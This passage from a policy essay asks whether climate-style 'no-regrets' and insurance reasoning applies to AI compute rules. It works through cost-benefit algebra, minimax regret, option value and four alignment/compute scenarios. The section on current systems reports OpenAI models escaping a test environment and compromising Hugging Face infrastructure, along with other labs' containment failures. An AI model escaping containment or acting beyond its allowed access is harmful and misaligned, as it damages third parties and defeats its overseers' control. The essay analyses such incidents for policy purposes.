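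The researchers collected each project's objectives, costs, expected benefits and rate of return into a database. They then sorted the benefits into three groups, which they call the "triple dividend": losses avoided when a disaster strikes, economic development such as new jobs and higher crop yields, and social or environmental gains such as better health. Projects can produce the last two kinds of benefit even if no disaster occurs.

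The total expected benefits were $1.4 trillion over ten years, or more than $10.50 for each dollar invested, and the average return was 27 per cent. WRI's article on the study says that over 65 per cent of the benefits with a money value were unrelated to climate shocks, while the press release, WRI (2025), says "over 50%". Both can be true, but the lower figure is safer to rely on.

The headline figures for returns are harder to reconcile. If a project costs one dollar at the start and its benefits arrive evenly over ten years, a return of 27 per cent means total benefits of about $3. For the total to reach $10.50 at the same return, nearly all the benefits would have to arrive in the tenth year. It is more likely that a few projects with very large expected benefits raised the total without raising the average return much.

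This matters because the benefits are predictions. *Strengthening the investment case for climate adaptation* finds that complete public data on realised benefits are lacking. In the Michigan homes that Fowlie and colleagues studied, measured energy savings were about 30 per cent of the prediction. Suppose the adaptation projects fell short as badly and half their benefits did not depend on a disaster. A project predicted to return $10.50 per dollar would still return about $1.60 without a disaster and pass the test, but one predicted to return $3 would return 45 cents and fail. Nobody knows whether development projects fall as far short of predictions as home insulation did, but the more typical project has little room for such a shortfall.

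WRI argues that its figures are too low because only 8 per cent of the appraisals put a money value on the full range of benefits. That is fair, but the appraisals may have been too optimistic about the benefits they did include, and the sample leaves out every proposal that the lenders turned down.

A strict no-regrets test would also exclude some of the benefits. WRI describes a forest project in Colombia with expected emission cuts worth $1.45 billion, against $1.2 billion in avoided losses and $31 million in other social and environmental gains. The emission cuts have value even if no flood ever reaches the project area, but not if climate change is harmless, a case the test has to cover. In Vietnam, a drainage project's possible benefits include higher land prices and shorter journeys on new roads. Land that floods less should sell for more, so an appraisal that adds the price rise to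 the avoided flood damage may count the same benefit twice. The government could also shorten journeys by building the roads without the drains.

Lenders have promised to fund adaptation, which gives them a reason to describe ordinary projects that way. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that hundreds of World Bank projects with a climate label appeared to have little to do with climate change. In a paper for Oxfam, Acharya, Sørensen and Dejgaard (2024) estimated that the Asian Development Bank had overstated adaptation finance by an average of 44 per cent in the projects they assessed. Neither study examined WRI's sample, but its projects come from the same kind of lender. If some of them are really ordinary roads and clinics, that would help explain why most of their benefits don't depend on the weather. Such projects may still be excellent investments, but they are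 weaker evidence of what climate protection is worth when climate hazards don't occur.

### Objections to the label

A measure can pass the test and still be a poor use of money. If a district has $1 million to spend, a warning system that gains $1 million passes, but so does a clinic that gains $3 million. If the district chooses the warning system, it loses the clinic, which economists call an opportunity cost. Defenders of no-regrets planning can reply that the test is only meant to remove bad options and that planners should rank the rest. That reply works if planners do rank them, which is difficult without the cost-benefit analysis that IUCN says organisations neglect.

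As in mitigation, a measure with a net gain can still leave some people worse off, and New and colleagues warn that adaptation goes wrong when planners overlook its effects on people with low incomes. A ban on building in a flood plain may save a city money but ruin a family whose only asset is a plot of land there. Sometimes a measure can be redesigned to include the people who would lose out. In Uganda, IUCN found that farmers outside a scheme that paid for restoring land felt left out and stopped cooperating. IUCN then introduced a fund open to everyone in the community, and a related project has used the same kind of fund in 98 villages. The cost of such remedies should be included in the test.

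Maladaptation, in which a measure meant to protect people leaves them worse off or more exposed, is more troubling. New and colleagues find some potential for it in adaptation options across all the main climate risks. They place success and maladaptation at opposite ends of one scale, and a project's position on it can change over time and depends on who is judging. A measure that turns out to be maladaptive was by definition never no-regrets, but a planner has to choose before the results are in. Checking the results afterwards would help, but few governments do so routinely. According to New and colleagues, only about a third of countries have taken steps towards a national system for monitoring adaptation, and fewer than half of those countries report on what they have carried out.

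The last objection is that "no regrets" makes governments comfortable with small steps. Measures that are worthwhile in today's climate tend to be modest improvements to what already exists, such as better forecasts and pipes that leak less. New and colleagues report that most current adaptation is incremental in this way, and they expect deeper changes to become more necessary as the climate warms. Bert Bolin made much the same point about energy efficiency in 1989. Willows and Connell add that a series of small adjustments may cost more overall than one long-term plan. They also note that governments that adopt no-regret and low-regret options still have to make the expensive decisions, such as whether to build a reservoir.

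Small steps are well justified when they give planners time and better information arrives in the meantime. New and colleagues also caution that the deeper changes, such as moving whole communities, can impose large and unequal burdens, so a government has reason not to rush into them. Willows and Connell accept delay provided that the present risk is tolerable and planners set in advance the level of climate risk at which they will reconsider the larger measures.

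## The test written out, and how insurance differs from it

People buy fire insurance every year for houses that never burn down, and few of them think it a mistake. Yet the purchase fails the no-regrets test, because the buyer loses the premium if there is no fire. A government may likewise have good reason to adopt a rule about AI chips that fails the test, but it needs a different argument from the one for repairing leaks. A little algebra shows how the two arguments differ.

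### The formula

Suppose a measure costs society C and brings co-benefits worth b, both relative to the baseline. Both arise whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the measure has no other effects, so its net value is b − C.

In a hard scenario the measure may also change how much harm AI does. It has some chance, q, of averting a loss L. It also has some chance, r, of backfiring and causing an extra loss M, for instance by leading developers to hide their work from the authorities. On average it reduces losses by

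G = qL − rM

so in a hard scenario the measure is worth b − C + G. If p is the probability that alignment is hard, the expected value of the measure is

b − C + pG

A measure is no-regrets only if b is at least C and no scenario turns the total negative. Backfiring counts as a scenario, so the surplus b − C would have to be at least M. Surpluses are usually modest, and M could be enormous. A measure with a realistic chance of backfiring badly therefore can't be no-regrets, however useful it is otherwise.

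A measure is insurance if b is less than C but G more than makes up the difference. The difference, C − b, is the premium, which society loses if alignment is easy. The measure is worth its premium when p is higher than

break-even probability = (C − b) ÷ G

If informed people disagree about whether G is positive or negative, the measure is a bet. Greater danger doesn't strengthen the case for a bet, because a higher p also multiplies the harm the measure does if its critics are right. If everyone agrees that G is smaller than the premium, the measure is a loss, and nobody should want it even if the danger is certain.

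| Category | Easy scenario | Hard scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No-regrets | Gains or breaks even | Gains or breaks even, whatever happens |
| Insurance | Loses the premium | Gains on average |
| Bet | Usually loses | May gain or lose on average, and people disagree which |
| Plain loss | Loses | Loses on average |

The table has no row for a measure that has a net benefit in the easy scenario and a small, agreed risk of backfiring in the hard one, with G still positive. Such a measure is worth adopting on average at any value of p, but its supporters shouldn't call it no-regrets, because people would regret adopting it if it backfired.

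The formula also works for climate measures. For the $100 million sea wall in the adaptation example, the premium is $80 million and the extra gain if the sea rises is $280 million, so the wall is worth building if the chance of a large rise is above 29 per cent. In these terms, UKCIP's "low regret" measures are insurance with a small premium.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that in a hard scenario AI would cause a loss of $1 trillion, and that each of two measures has a 10 per cent chance of preventing it. One measure costs $60 million and the other $50 billion. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance that the expensive measure backfires and causes an extra loss of $1 trillion.

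| | Cheap measure | Expensive measure | Expensive measure that may backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $60 million | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Co-benefits (b) | $20 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Premium (C − b) | $40 million | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Average gain in the hard scenario (G) | $100 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Break-even probability | 0.04% | 40% | 80% |

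None of these is a no-regrets measure, since all of them lose money if alignment is easy. But someone who puts the chance that alignment is hard at only one in a thousand should still buy the cheap one, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent, a very worried view by most standards, should turn down the expensive one.

The cheap measure can also be worthwhile even if the estimates are far off. If its chance of averting the loss is 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, its break-even probability is still only 4 per cent. Small errors matter much more for the expensive measure. When its chance of backfiring reaches 6 per cent, its break-even probability is 100 per cent, and above that it is a loss at any probability. Any panel of experts would struggle to tell a 5 per cent chance of backfiring from a 7 per cent one.

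A cheap measure can still have a negative G. If the cheap measure had an 11 per cent chance of backfiring on the same scale, it would add $10 billion to expected losses in the hard scenario, 250 times its premium. The assumption that a $60 million measure is as likely to avert a catastrophe as a $50 billion one is also generous, since measures are often cheap because they do little.

Timing can change the answer too. If the whole cost falls now but the loss would come in twenty years, discounting at 3 per cent a year reduces the expensive measure's G from $100 billion to about $55 billion and raises its break-even probability to 72 per cent. At 6 per cent, G is worth $31 billion, less than the premium. Climate economists have argued for decades over which rate to use and still disagree. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, calls the choice "highly consequential", because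 lower rates favour faster cuts in emissions.

### Greenhouse insurance and its price

Climate economists were making the insurance argument by the time of the Rio treaty. In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, Manne and Richels (1992) used a computer model, Global 2100, to estimate the cost, region by region, of meeting the emissions targets that governments were then discussing. They concluded that cutting emissions was only one possible response to the danger, and they looked for the cheapest combination of emission cuts, new technology and research to settle the scientific questions.

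The argument doesn't depend on knowing how bad warming will be. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, describes how Manne and Richels calculated a hedging strategy, a path for emissions to follow until the limit needed, if any, is known. They assumed a 60 per cent chance that no limit would be needed, and chances of 24 and 16 per cent that the world would need to meet one of two targets. Preparing only for the most likely case would mean doing nothing, whereas a planner who hedges weighs the cost of cuts that prove unnecessary against the cost of having to make very rapid cuts later.

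The premium could be high. *EPRI Journal*, the magazine of the American electricity industry's research institute, reported results from the same model in *The cost of greenhouse insurance* (1992). Meeting the targets put forward at Rio could eventually cost developed countries several per cent of their gross domestic product (GDP) every year, and greenhouse gases would still build up in the atmosphere. Allowing more time for new technology to arrive would cut the cost a good deal, with little change in total emissions over the century.

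Yohe's *Hedging and tolerable windows* reports that a group comparing climate models got a much smaller figure for a different kind of hedge. The group found that hedging against very harmful but unlikely events added only a little to the most efficient carbon tax. Yet Yohe's own results suggested that unusually severe early cuts could be justified if governments insisted on keeping both the pace and the amount of warming within tight limits. The cost of climate insurance therefore depends heavily on what governments insist on protecting.

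Adler and colleagues, writing in 2000 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted the comparison with insurance but argued that the premium was too high. They were criticising the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that required industrialised countries to cut their emissions. They said that the controls needed to meet it could cost as much as 2 per cent of GDP, while stabilising the atmosphere would take worldwide emissions cuts of 60 to 80 per cent, far more than the Protocol required. They also cited a study co-written by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, which put the Protocol's costs at about seven times the damage it would avert. In the notation above, they were arguing that C was large and q was small.

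They also objected that climate policy has dangers of its own. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, had compared inaction to staking one's life savings on a bet, which nobody should do even with the odds in their favour. Adler and colleagues replied that this comparison assumes refusing the bet has no downside. If emission controls slow economic growth, they argued, society will have less wealth to cope with disasters of any kind. Their argument is about rM, which Schneider's comparison leaves out.

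The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on estimates that look weak today. Adler and colleagues treated it as an open question whether moderate warming would do any net harm. A 2026 statement from the American Meteorological Society, which Manski quotes, says that climate change is "harmful overall". Even so, the averted damage would have to be seven times the study's estimate for the Protocol to break even. A single cost-benefit ratio can also undervalue a treaty that achieves little alone but makes later agreements possible.

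Another problem with requiring the protection to be worth more than the premium is that ordinary insurance doesn't meet that requirement on average, because insurers have to cover their expenses. If a $300,000 house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300, and an insurer might charge $400. Buying the policy still makes sense if a fire would ruin the owner. By the same reasoning, a cautious government could adopt a measure when p is somewhat below the break-even probability, provided that it is just as cautious about M.

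The comparison with insurance also makes policy look better than it should. An insurer pays out after a fire, but a rule about emissions or chips compensates nobody and helps only if it prevents some of the damage. If it prevents none, it gives no protection, however likely the damage was. Advocates therefore have to defend their estimate of q as well as p.

### The probabilities each argument needs

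The no-regrets test doesn't use p, so people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still agree on the result. They only need to agree on the list of scenarios and on what happens in each.

An insurance argument requires an estimate of p, or at least a judgement about whether p is above or below the break-even probability. If the break-even probability is 0.04 per cent, the judgement is easy. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously would put p higher than that, so a government could adopt the cheap measure without settling the debate about alignment. If it is 40 per cent, that debate matters a great deal. An insurance argument also requires estimates of q, r, L and M, and for advanced AI nobody has past cases from which to measure them.

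Manski recommends that planners maximise expected welfare when they can defend a set of probabilities, and use a rule that doesn't require probabilities when they can't. He complains that public reports on climate change often don't compare the cost of reducing emissions with the damage from climate change. In 2025 the US National Academies concluded that greenhouse gas emissions endanger Americans, but their report did not discuss the cost of reducing them. Reports by sceptics, he says, stress the cost and play down the damage. Readers of either kind of report learn only one side of the comparison, so they cannot tell whether the premium is worth paying.

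The sum becomes less useful when the possible loss is vast. Kunreuther, Gupta and colleagues (2014) warn in *Integrated Risk and Uncertainty Assessment of Climate Change Response Policies*, a chapter of an IPCC report, that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for unlikely catastrophes whose expected cost is infinite. As L grows, the break-even probability of any measure with a positive G falls towards zero, so almost any premium looks worth paying. If the measure could also cause the same catastrophe, so that M equals L, then G is (q − r)L, which is positive only if q is larger than r. For someone who fears that AI could kill everybody, the cost of a measure matters far less than whether it makes that outcome more or less likely, which is also what separates insurance from a bet.

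### Savage's regret

Decision theorists use "regret" in a different sense. It goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage and his article *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Savage regret compares what a choice yields with the best that was available:

Savage regret = the best available result in that scenario − the result of the option chosen

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, preferred to call this quantity "loss" because he found the word "regret" too "charged with emotion". He illustrated it with an even-money bet on an event. Someone who takes the bet gains one unit if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, while someone who declines neither gains nor loses.

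| | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't | Regret if the event happens | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Declining the bet can never lose money, but it has a regret of 1 if the event happens, because betting would have won. In climate policy, "no regrets" only requires that a measure do no worse than the baseline. A government that does nothing passes that test, because its costs and benefits are zero in every scenario. Its Savage regret could still be immense if a measure it ignored would have prevented a disaster. Willows and Connell took the stricter standard of zero Savage regret from decision theory, and hardly any real policy meets it.

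The difference matters when a no-regrets measure crowds out a better one. Suppose an authority has the staff for only one new programme. It could publish better statistics on chip sales, which would bring a net gain of $10 million whether alignment is easy or hard. Or it could adopt the cheap insurance measure from the earlier example. In millions of dollars, the results are:

| | Easy scenario | Hard scenario | Largest Savage regret |
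|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 99,960 |
| Publish statistics | +10 | +10 | 99,950 |
| Cheap insurance | −40 | +99,960 | 50 |

Of the two programmes, only the statistics pass the no-regrets test. But the insurance is the better choice if p is above 0.05 per cent, where its expected value passes $10 million. The authority should do both if it can. It makes a mistake only if it publishes the statistics, announces that it has acted on AI, and has no staff or political support left for the insurance.

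Adler and colleagues proposed a no-regrets programme that they admitted might not reduce total emissions. It would end energy subsidies, deregulate electricity and let airlines fly more direct routes, which they said could save up to 17 per cent of the energy used per flight.

### Choosing by the largest regret

The last column of that table can be used to decide without probabilities, by choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under this rule, called minimax regret, the choice here is the insurance. In Savage's betting example, following the rule in effect means tossing a coin to decide whether to bet, which lowers the average regret to one half whether or not the event happens.

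Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that planners like minimax regret because it follows a clear procedure, which helps a public body avoid suspicion of favouritism, and because it gives weight to the scenarios in which the decision matters. A planner who minimised the worst possible cost might let one disaster decide the choice, even if all the options did almost equally badly in it. With costs drawn at random for three options and two equally likely scenarios, they found that minimax regret led to a slightly lower average cost than minimising the worst cost: 0.329 against 0.343, on a scale from 0 to 1.

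Their main criticism is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose officials are comparing a strict rule on chip sales with a light one, and then add a third option, a subsidy for sales abroad. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| | Easy scenario | Hard scenario | Largest regret without the subsidy on the list | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
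| Strict rule | −20 | +50 | 30 | 45 |
| Light rule | +10 | +10 | 40 | 40 |
| Subsidy | +25 | −100 | (not listed) | 150 |

When the officials have only the two rules to choose from, they choose the strict one. When the subsidy is added, they choose the light rule, although neither rule has changed and the subsidy is by far the worst option. The subsidy makes the strict rule look worse in the easy scenario, where the subsidy would have brought in $25 billion. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can exploit this when they propose the projects a planner chooses from. A chip seller that wanted the light rule would have good reason to suggest the subsidy.

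The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner has a single quantity to set, such as the size at which developers must report a training run, at most two scenarios determine the answer, so adding or removing an extreme scenario can change it a lot. A planner who avoids choosing probabilities this way still makes an equally arbitrary choice about which scenarios to list.

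Climate economists have tried the rule. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) combined six climate models with seven discount rates and compared 43 policies across the resulting 42 scenarios. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tested 100 policies in 100 versions of the world and concluded that allowing for uncertainty about the models favours faster emissions cuts. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that there is no reason to think any of the six climate models is correct. A list of models would be even harder to draw up for AI, which has no established ones.

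Savage later lost faith in the rule. In the preface to the 1972 edition of his book, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and said that personal probabilities, meaning a person's own degrees of belief, were the best guide available. On that view, a government has to estimate p, and the most it can do is state its estimate openly.

Machine learning researchers use the word in yet another sense. A "no-regret" learning algorithm makes a long series of choices and receives the result of each. Its total regret is the gap between its results and those of the best single option it could have stuck to throughout. The algorithm is called "no-regret" if its average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer, though it may do very badly in some rounds, especially early ones. This guarantee is valuable for choosing advertisements or routes through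 a network, but it is of little use to a government that will make a few large decisions about AI and might not recover from a bad one.

### Robust plans and the value of waiting

Another group of methods is meant to find policies that do acceptably well in many futures. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) contrasts these methods with the older practice of agreeing on a forecast and choosing the best policy for it. Analysts test a plan against a wide range of futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and design it so that governments can adjust it as they learn. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used one such method, robust decision making, to look for ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable to water shortages.

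A robust plan may lose money in some futures, so it need not be no-regrets. Whether a plan is robust depends on what counts as an acceptable loss. If a government will accept a loss of up to $100 million, the cheap insurance in the example is acceptable in the easy scenario but the expensive insurance is not. That standard is a political judgement, and a government that claims its plan is robust should say what standard it used.

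Waiting can also be worth something. If the expensive measure carries no risk of backfiring and p is 30 per cent, adopting it now has an expected value of −$40 billion + 0.3 × $100 billion, or −$10 billion, so a government that had to decide today should refuse. But if the government could wait until it learned whether alignment was hard, it would pay the $40 billion only if the measure was needed. It would then have a 30 per cent chance of a $60 billion net gain, worth $18 billion on average. Anything that keeps this choice open, such as an office able to introduce the measure quickly, is therefore worth up to $18 billion.

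A choice that leaves room to respond to later information has extra value, which economists call option value, or quasi-option value in models that leave out risk aversion. Ha-Duong traces the idea to two 1974 papers and illustrates it with a dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Neither the valley nor the money spent on the dam could be recovered, so both potential losses are reasons to wait for better information. In climate policy the risks of irreversible loss conflict, because delay lets greenhouse gases build up for generations, while early action commits money to equipment that may prove unnecessary.

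Studies disagree about which consideration is stronger. According to Ha-Duong, one found that uncertainty raised the best rate of emission cuts by about half, others found that the prospect of further learning favoured smaller cuts at first, and another found that this prospect made little difference. In his own model, a government chose between early and delayed cuts, then set a long-term limit on carbon dioxide in 2020 after learning how harmful warming would be. The danger of irreversible climate change usually outweighed the danger of wasted investment. The option value of early cuts was about half of their apparent extra cost, so ignoring later learning made them look considerably more expensive than they were.

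The $18 billion in the AI example depends on the information arriving in time. If waiting halved the measure's benefit in the hard scenario, the option would be worth 0.3 × $10 billion, or $3 billion. If the first clear sign of danger were the disaster itself, the option would be worth nothing. Its value also depends on the danger being possible. Someone certain that alignment is easy would place no value on being able to respond if it proves hard, so option value belongs in the insurance argument and can't be part of b.

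## Which AI scenarios the test must cover, and where the climate comparison fails

Testing rules about compute requires more than two scenarios, easy alignment and hard alignment, because such rules act only on chips. If a developer could build the most capable AI with a few hundred chips, an authority could monitor every large data centre in the world and still miss that system.

### Four scenarios

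The list must also cover whether the most capable AI will keep needing large amounts of compute. Combining that question with the one about alignment gives four scenarios.

| | Large compute stays necessary | Large compute stops being necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | A few companies run reliable systems in giant data centres | Thousands of developers run reliable systems, many on rented chips |
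| Alignment is hard | A few companies build systems they can't dependably control, at sites an authority can find | Many people can build such systems, in places nobody is watching |

If alignment is easy and advanced AI requires large amounts of compute, AI systems do what their owners want, and any trouble comes from the owners. *AI Preparedness*, a study by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a similar future called "Big AI", in which a handful of firms dominate and could restrict access to their systems or extract concessions. A compute rule would apply to the right companies, but there would be few AI accidents for it to prevent.

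If alignment is easy and capable systems need little compute, those systems become widespread. CFG's "Plateau" scenario is close to this. Progress slows, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread widely. That makes misuse easier. A rule aimed at large clusters would miss most of the people responsible for the misuse, while companies that still owned such clusters would have to keep filing the required paperwork.

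A compute rule could do the most good in the scenario of hard alignment with large compute. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, think the present course is likely to lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. The tools they consider include controls on specialised chips.

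If alignment is hard and dangerous AI can be built with little compute, the danger is the same, but outsiders can no longer detect it by tracking chips. Barnett and Scher think outsiders can probably see much of what leading AI projects are doing today, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. If it did, a compute rule would keep most of its costs but prevent almost none of the harm.

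An insurance argument for a compute rule should therefore use the probability that alignment is hard and large compute is still necessary. Suppose a rule is worthwhile only if that probability is above 20 per cent. If a government sees a 30 per cent chance that alignment is hard and an even chance that large compute will stay necessary, and treats the two questions as unrelated, the combined probability is 15 per cent. The rule is then not worthwhile, although it would seem so if the government considered only the 30 per cent. The questions may well be related. An AI system that could automate AI research might find ways to train its successors with far less compute and also be unusually hard to control. More of the danger would then lie in scenarios where compute rules don't work.

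### Will large compute stay necessary?

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives an example of how quickly a threshold can become outdated. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was among the best models of its day. The final training run for its underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, and one cheap model can't show how fast costs are falling in general. Even so, the bill would have missed a model its drafters would surely have wanted to cover.

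The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that monitoring the data centres where AI is trained will become less and less practical as training gets cheaper.

By contrast, CFG reports that the cost of training the leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Building a better system can become more expensive even as matching an existing one becomes cheaper.

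Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand H100s, running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, would need about 40 years to do that much computation. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a rate chosen purely for illustration, then after five years the same thousand chips could train an equally capable model in two months. If the leading companies had kept buying chips, they would by then have a much stronger model.

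The most capable AI systems will probably still need large amounts of compute over the next few years, since companies keep spending more on it despite strong reasons to economise. But a chip registry or licensing system may have to last much longer than that. Some dangers appear at a fixed level of capability, and a small amount of compute may be enough to reach that level well before the most capable systems stop needing large amounts.

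### Do current systems stay within their limits?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers (LawAI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of one another, according to LawAI's notice of a discussion on the subject.

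These incidents count against one of the more reassuring arguments in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and ignores traffic laws. They say its developers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important job. OpenAI's models did fail in a test, as the argument predicts, but the test harmed another company.

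The incidents mainly weaken the claim that alignment is already easy. They don't show that it is hard in the sense that matters most. OpenAI told the public and the European Commission's AI Office what had happened, and developers can learn from a failure they know about. Incidents like these would occur whether alignment takes a lot of ordinary engineering or is close to impossible.

Few experts were making that claim. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors, whose widely read forecast predicts very rapid progress. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says alignment is unsolved and AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. The two groups disagree about how much this matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls, such as limits on what a system may do,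 to help contain the problem. The *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. The comparison suits a test built on scenarios because it treats easy and hard alignment as possible facts about the world that research might uncover. But astronomers knew which measurements to take, whereas alignment researchers can't say as confidently which experiment would settle their question. A government therefore has to keep both possibilities on its list of scenarios for now.

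### When the authority is the danger

Each of the four scenarios also needs a check on what would happen if the authority holding the data or powers abused them. Winter and Bullock discuss a possible example, a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. On their reading, the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for taking a lawful position in a contract negotiation. They add that a government might badly need the same powers in a real emergency, but they left broader emergency powers out of their own proposals because they feared abuse.

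Abuse is possible whether or not alignment is hard. It could be worse if alignment is easy, because a system that reliably obeys its owner will also obey an official who wants to spy on opponents. A measure can therefore fail the no-regrets test even when the AI itself is harmless. Supporters of strong controls don't deny the problem. Barnett and Scher rate their own Off Switch plan as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but as moderate-risk for bad "lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime.

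The check should compare the abuse a measure would allow with what the government can already do. If any possible abuse counted, almost every measure would fail, since any file can leak and any official can be corrupt. A form that lists a company's chips adds little to the power of a government that can already demand the company's records in court, but deciding who may buy chips gives a government a new way to put a company out of business. A measure should count as no-regrets only if its surplus is large enough to cover the extra abuse that is realistic under the country's laws and courts.

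Restricting lawful use can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating this principle. The harm is much greater when a rule forbids a purchase than when it requires a report.

### No-regrets reasoning in AI policy

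AI policy writers already use this kind of reasoning, and a few use the phrase itself. Narayanan and Kapoor describe several groups of policies as "no regret" because they would help however AI develops. Their examples include transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and whistleblower protections. They reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, and name export controls on hardware as an example.

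Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust anyone's estimate of the danger from AI. A car insurer has records of past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but forecasters of AI risk have neither records nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that policymakers should favour measures that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is close to the no-regrets test, except that they don't estimate what their policies would cost.

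The joint statement is better evidence that some measures make sense in very different futures, because its signatories disagree so sharply. The *AI 2027* authors give median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet in Asterisk's text, they all support independent audits, published safety measures, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. The text doesn't include compute reporting, chip tracking, export controls or any cost figures, and nobody who opposes AI regulation in general took part.

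Winter and Bullock propose a strategy closer to compute governance, "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but acquire the information, staff and legal authority to regulate later. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and would let governments spend almost unlimited sums, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. They concede that most of the programme would be redundant if AI progress levelled off, so much of it is insurance that taxpayers would pay for.

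CFG tested more than forty policies against five futures, from a plateau to a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement, and kept twenty. One of the twenty is an infrastructure for verifying international agreements, including hardware tracking. Evaluators scored each policy on robustness, urgency and political prospects. If three or more saw serious downsides in particular scenarios, CFG flagged the policy as potentially controversial, a milder standard than the no-regrets test. Barnett and Scher reason similarly when they say that the ability to monitor and halt AI development would be valuable even to people who doubt that alignment is a problem, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability. They may be right about the benefits, but a no-regrets test must also count the downsides.

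A related idea is that a government needs more evidence for larger commitments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes researchers who say that "highly committal policy" should be based on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. On that view, an email to a regulator would need little evidence, while a ban on sales would need a great deal.

Most of this work applies the label to measures concerning information about AI models and the competence of governments, and few writers apply it to compute. The phrase is still spreading. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used it for a package that followed an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" the technology. Companies can also come to see such measures as too weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that his company backed transparency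 laws in 2025, but he now thinks the risks justify binding rules like those for aircraft.

### The argument from climate policy

The case for borrowing the test from climate policy can be set out in four steps:

1. Compute measures, like flood warnings, would reduce harms that already exist.
2. Governments can list the plausible futures and judge how a measure would do in each.
3. The costs and benefits of a measure don't depend on how others react to it.
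4. Therefore some compute measures, like some flood warnings, are worth having in every plausible future.

AI already does harm, including to Hugging Face, but that harm supports a measure only if the measure reduces it. A government's knowledge of exactly how many chips OpenAI was using would not by itself have kept the company's models inside their test environment, though better containment might have. A flood warning system passes the no-regrets test because today's floods and future floods are the same kind of event. By contrast, the present problems that compute rules address, such as an ill-informed government or chips reaching forbidden buyers, differ in kind from an AI system that nobody can control. Reducing them may still be worth the cost, but each benefit needs its own evidence.

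Possible futures are also harder to list for AI. A climate planner can usually describe them as more or less of the same thing, such as rain or heat, and can say whether each makes a policy more or less useful. A flood warning system, for example, becomes more valuable if floods get worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that for AI, even the direction of a policy's effect is uncertain. Concentrating AI in a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would worsen the dangers they expect from ordinary AI, because many products would share the same weaknesses.

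Authors also choose very different scenarios. CFG's five differ in the speed of progress, market structure and relations between states, while Barnett and Scher's four describe how governments might respond. The four used here include none of these factors. A measure that passes in all four is no-regrets relative to this list, and a critic could fairly object by naming a fifth plausible scenario in which it fails.

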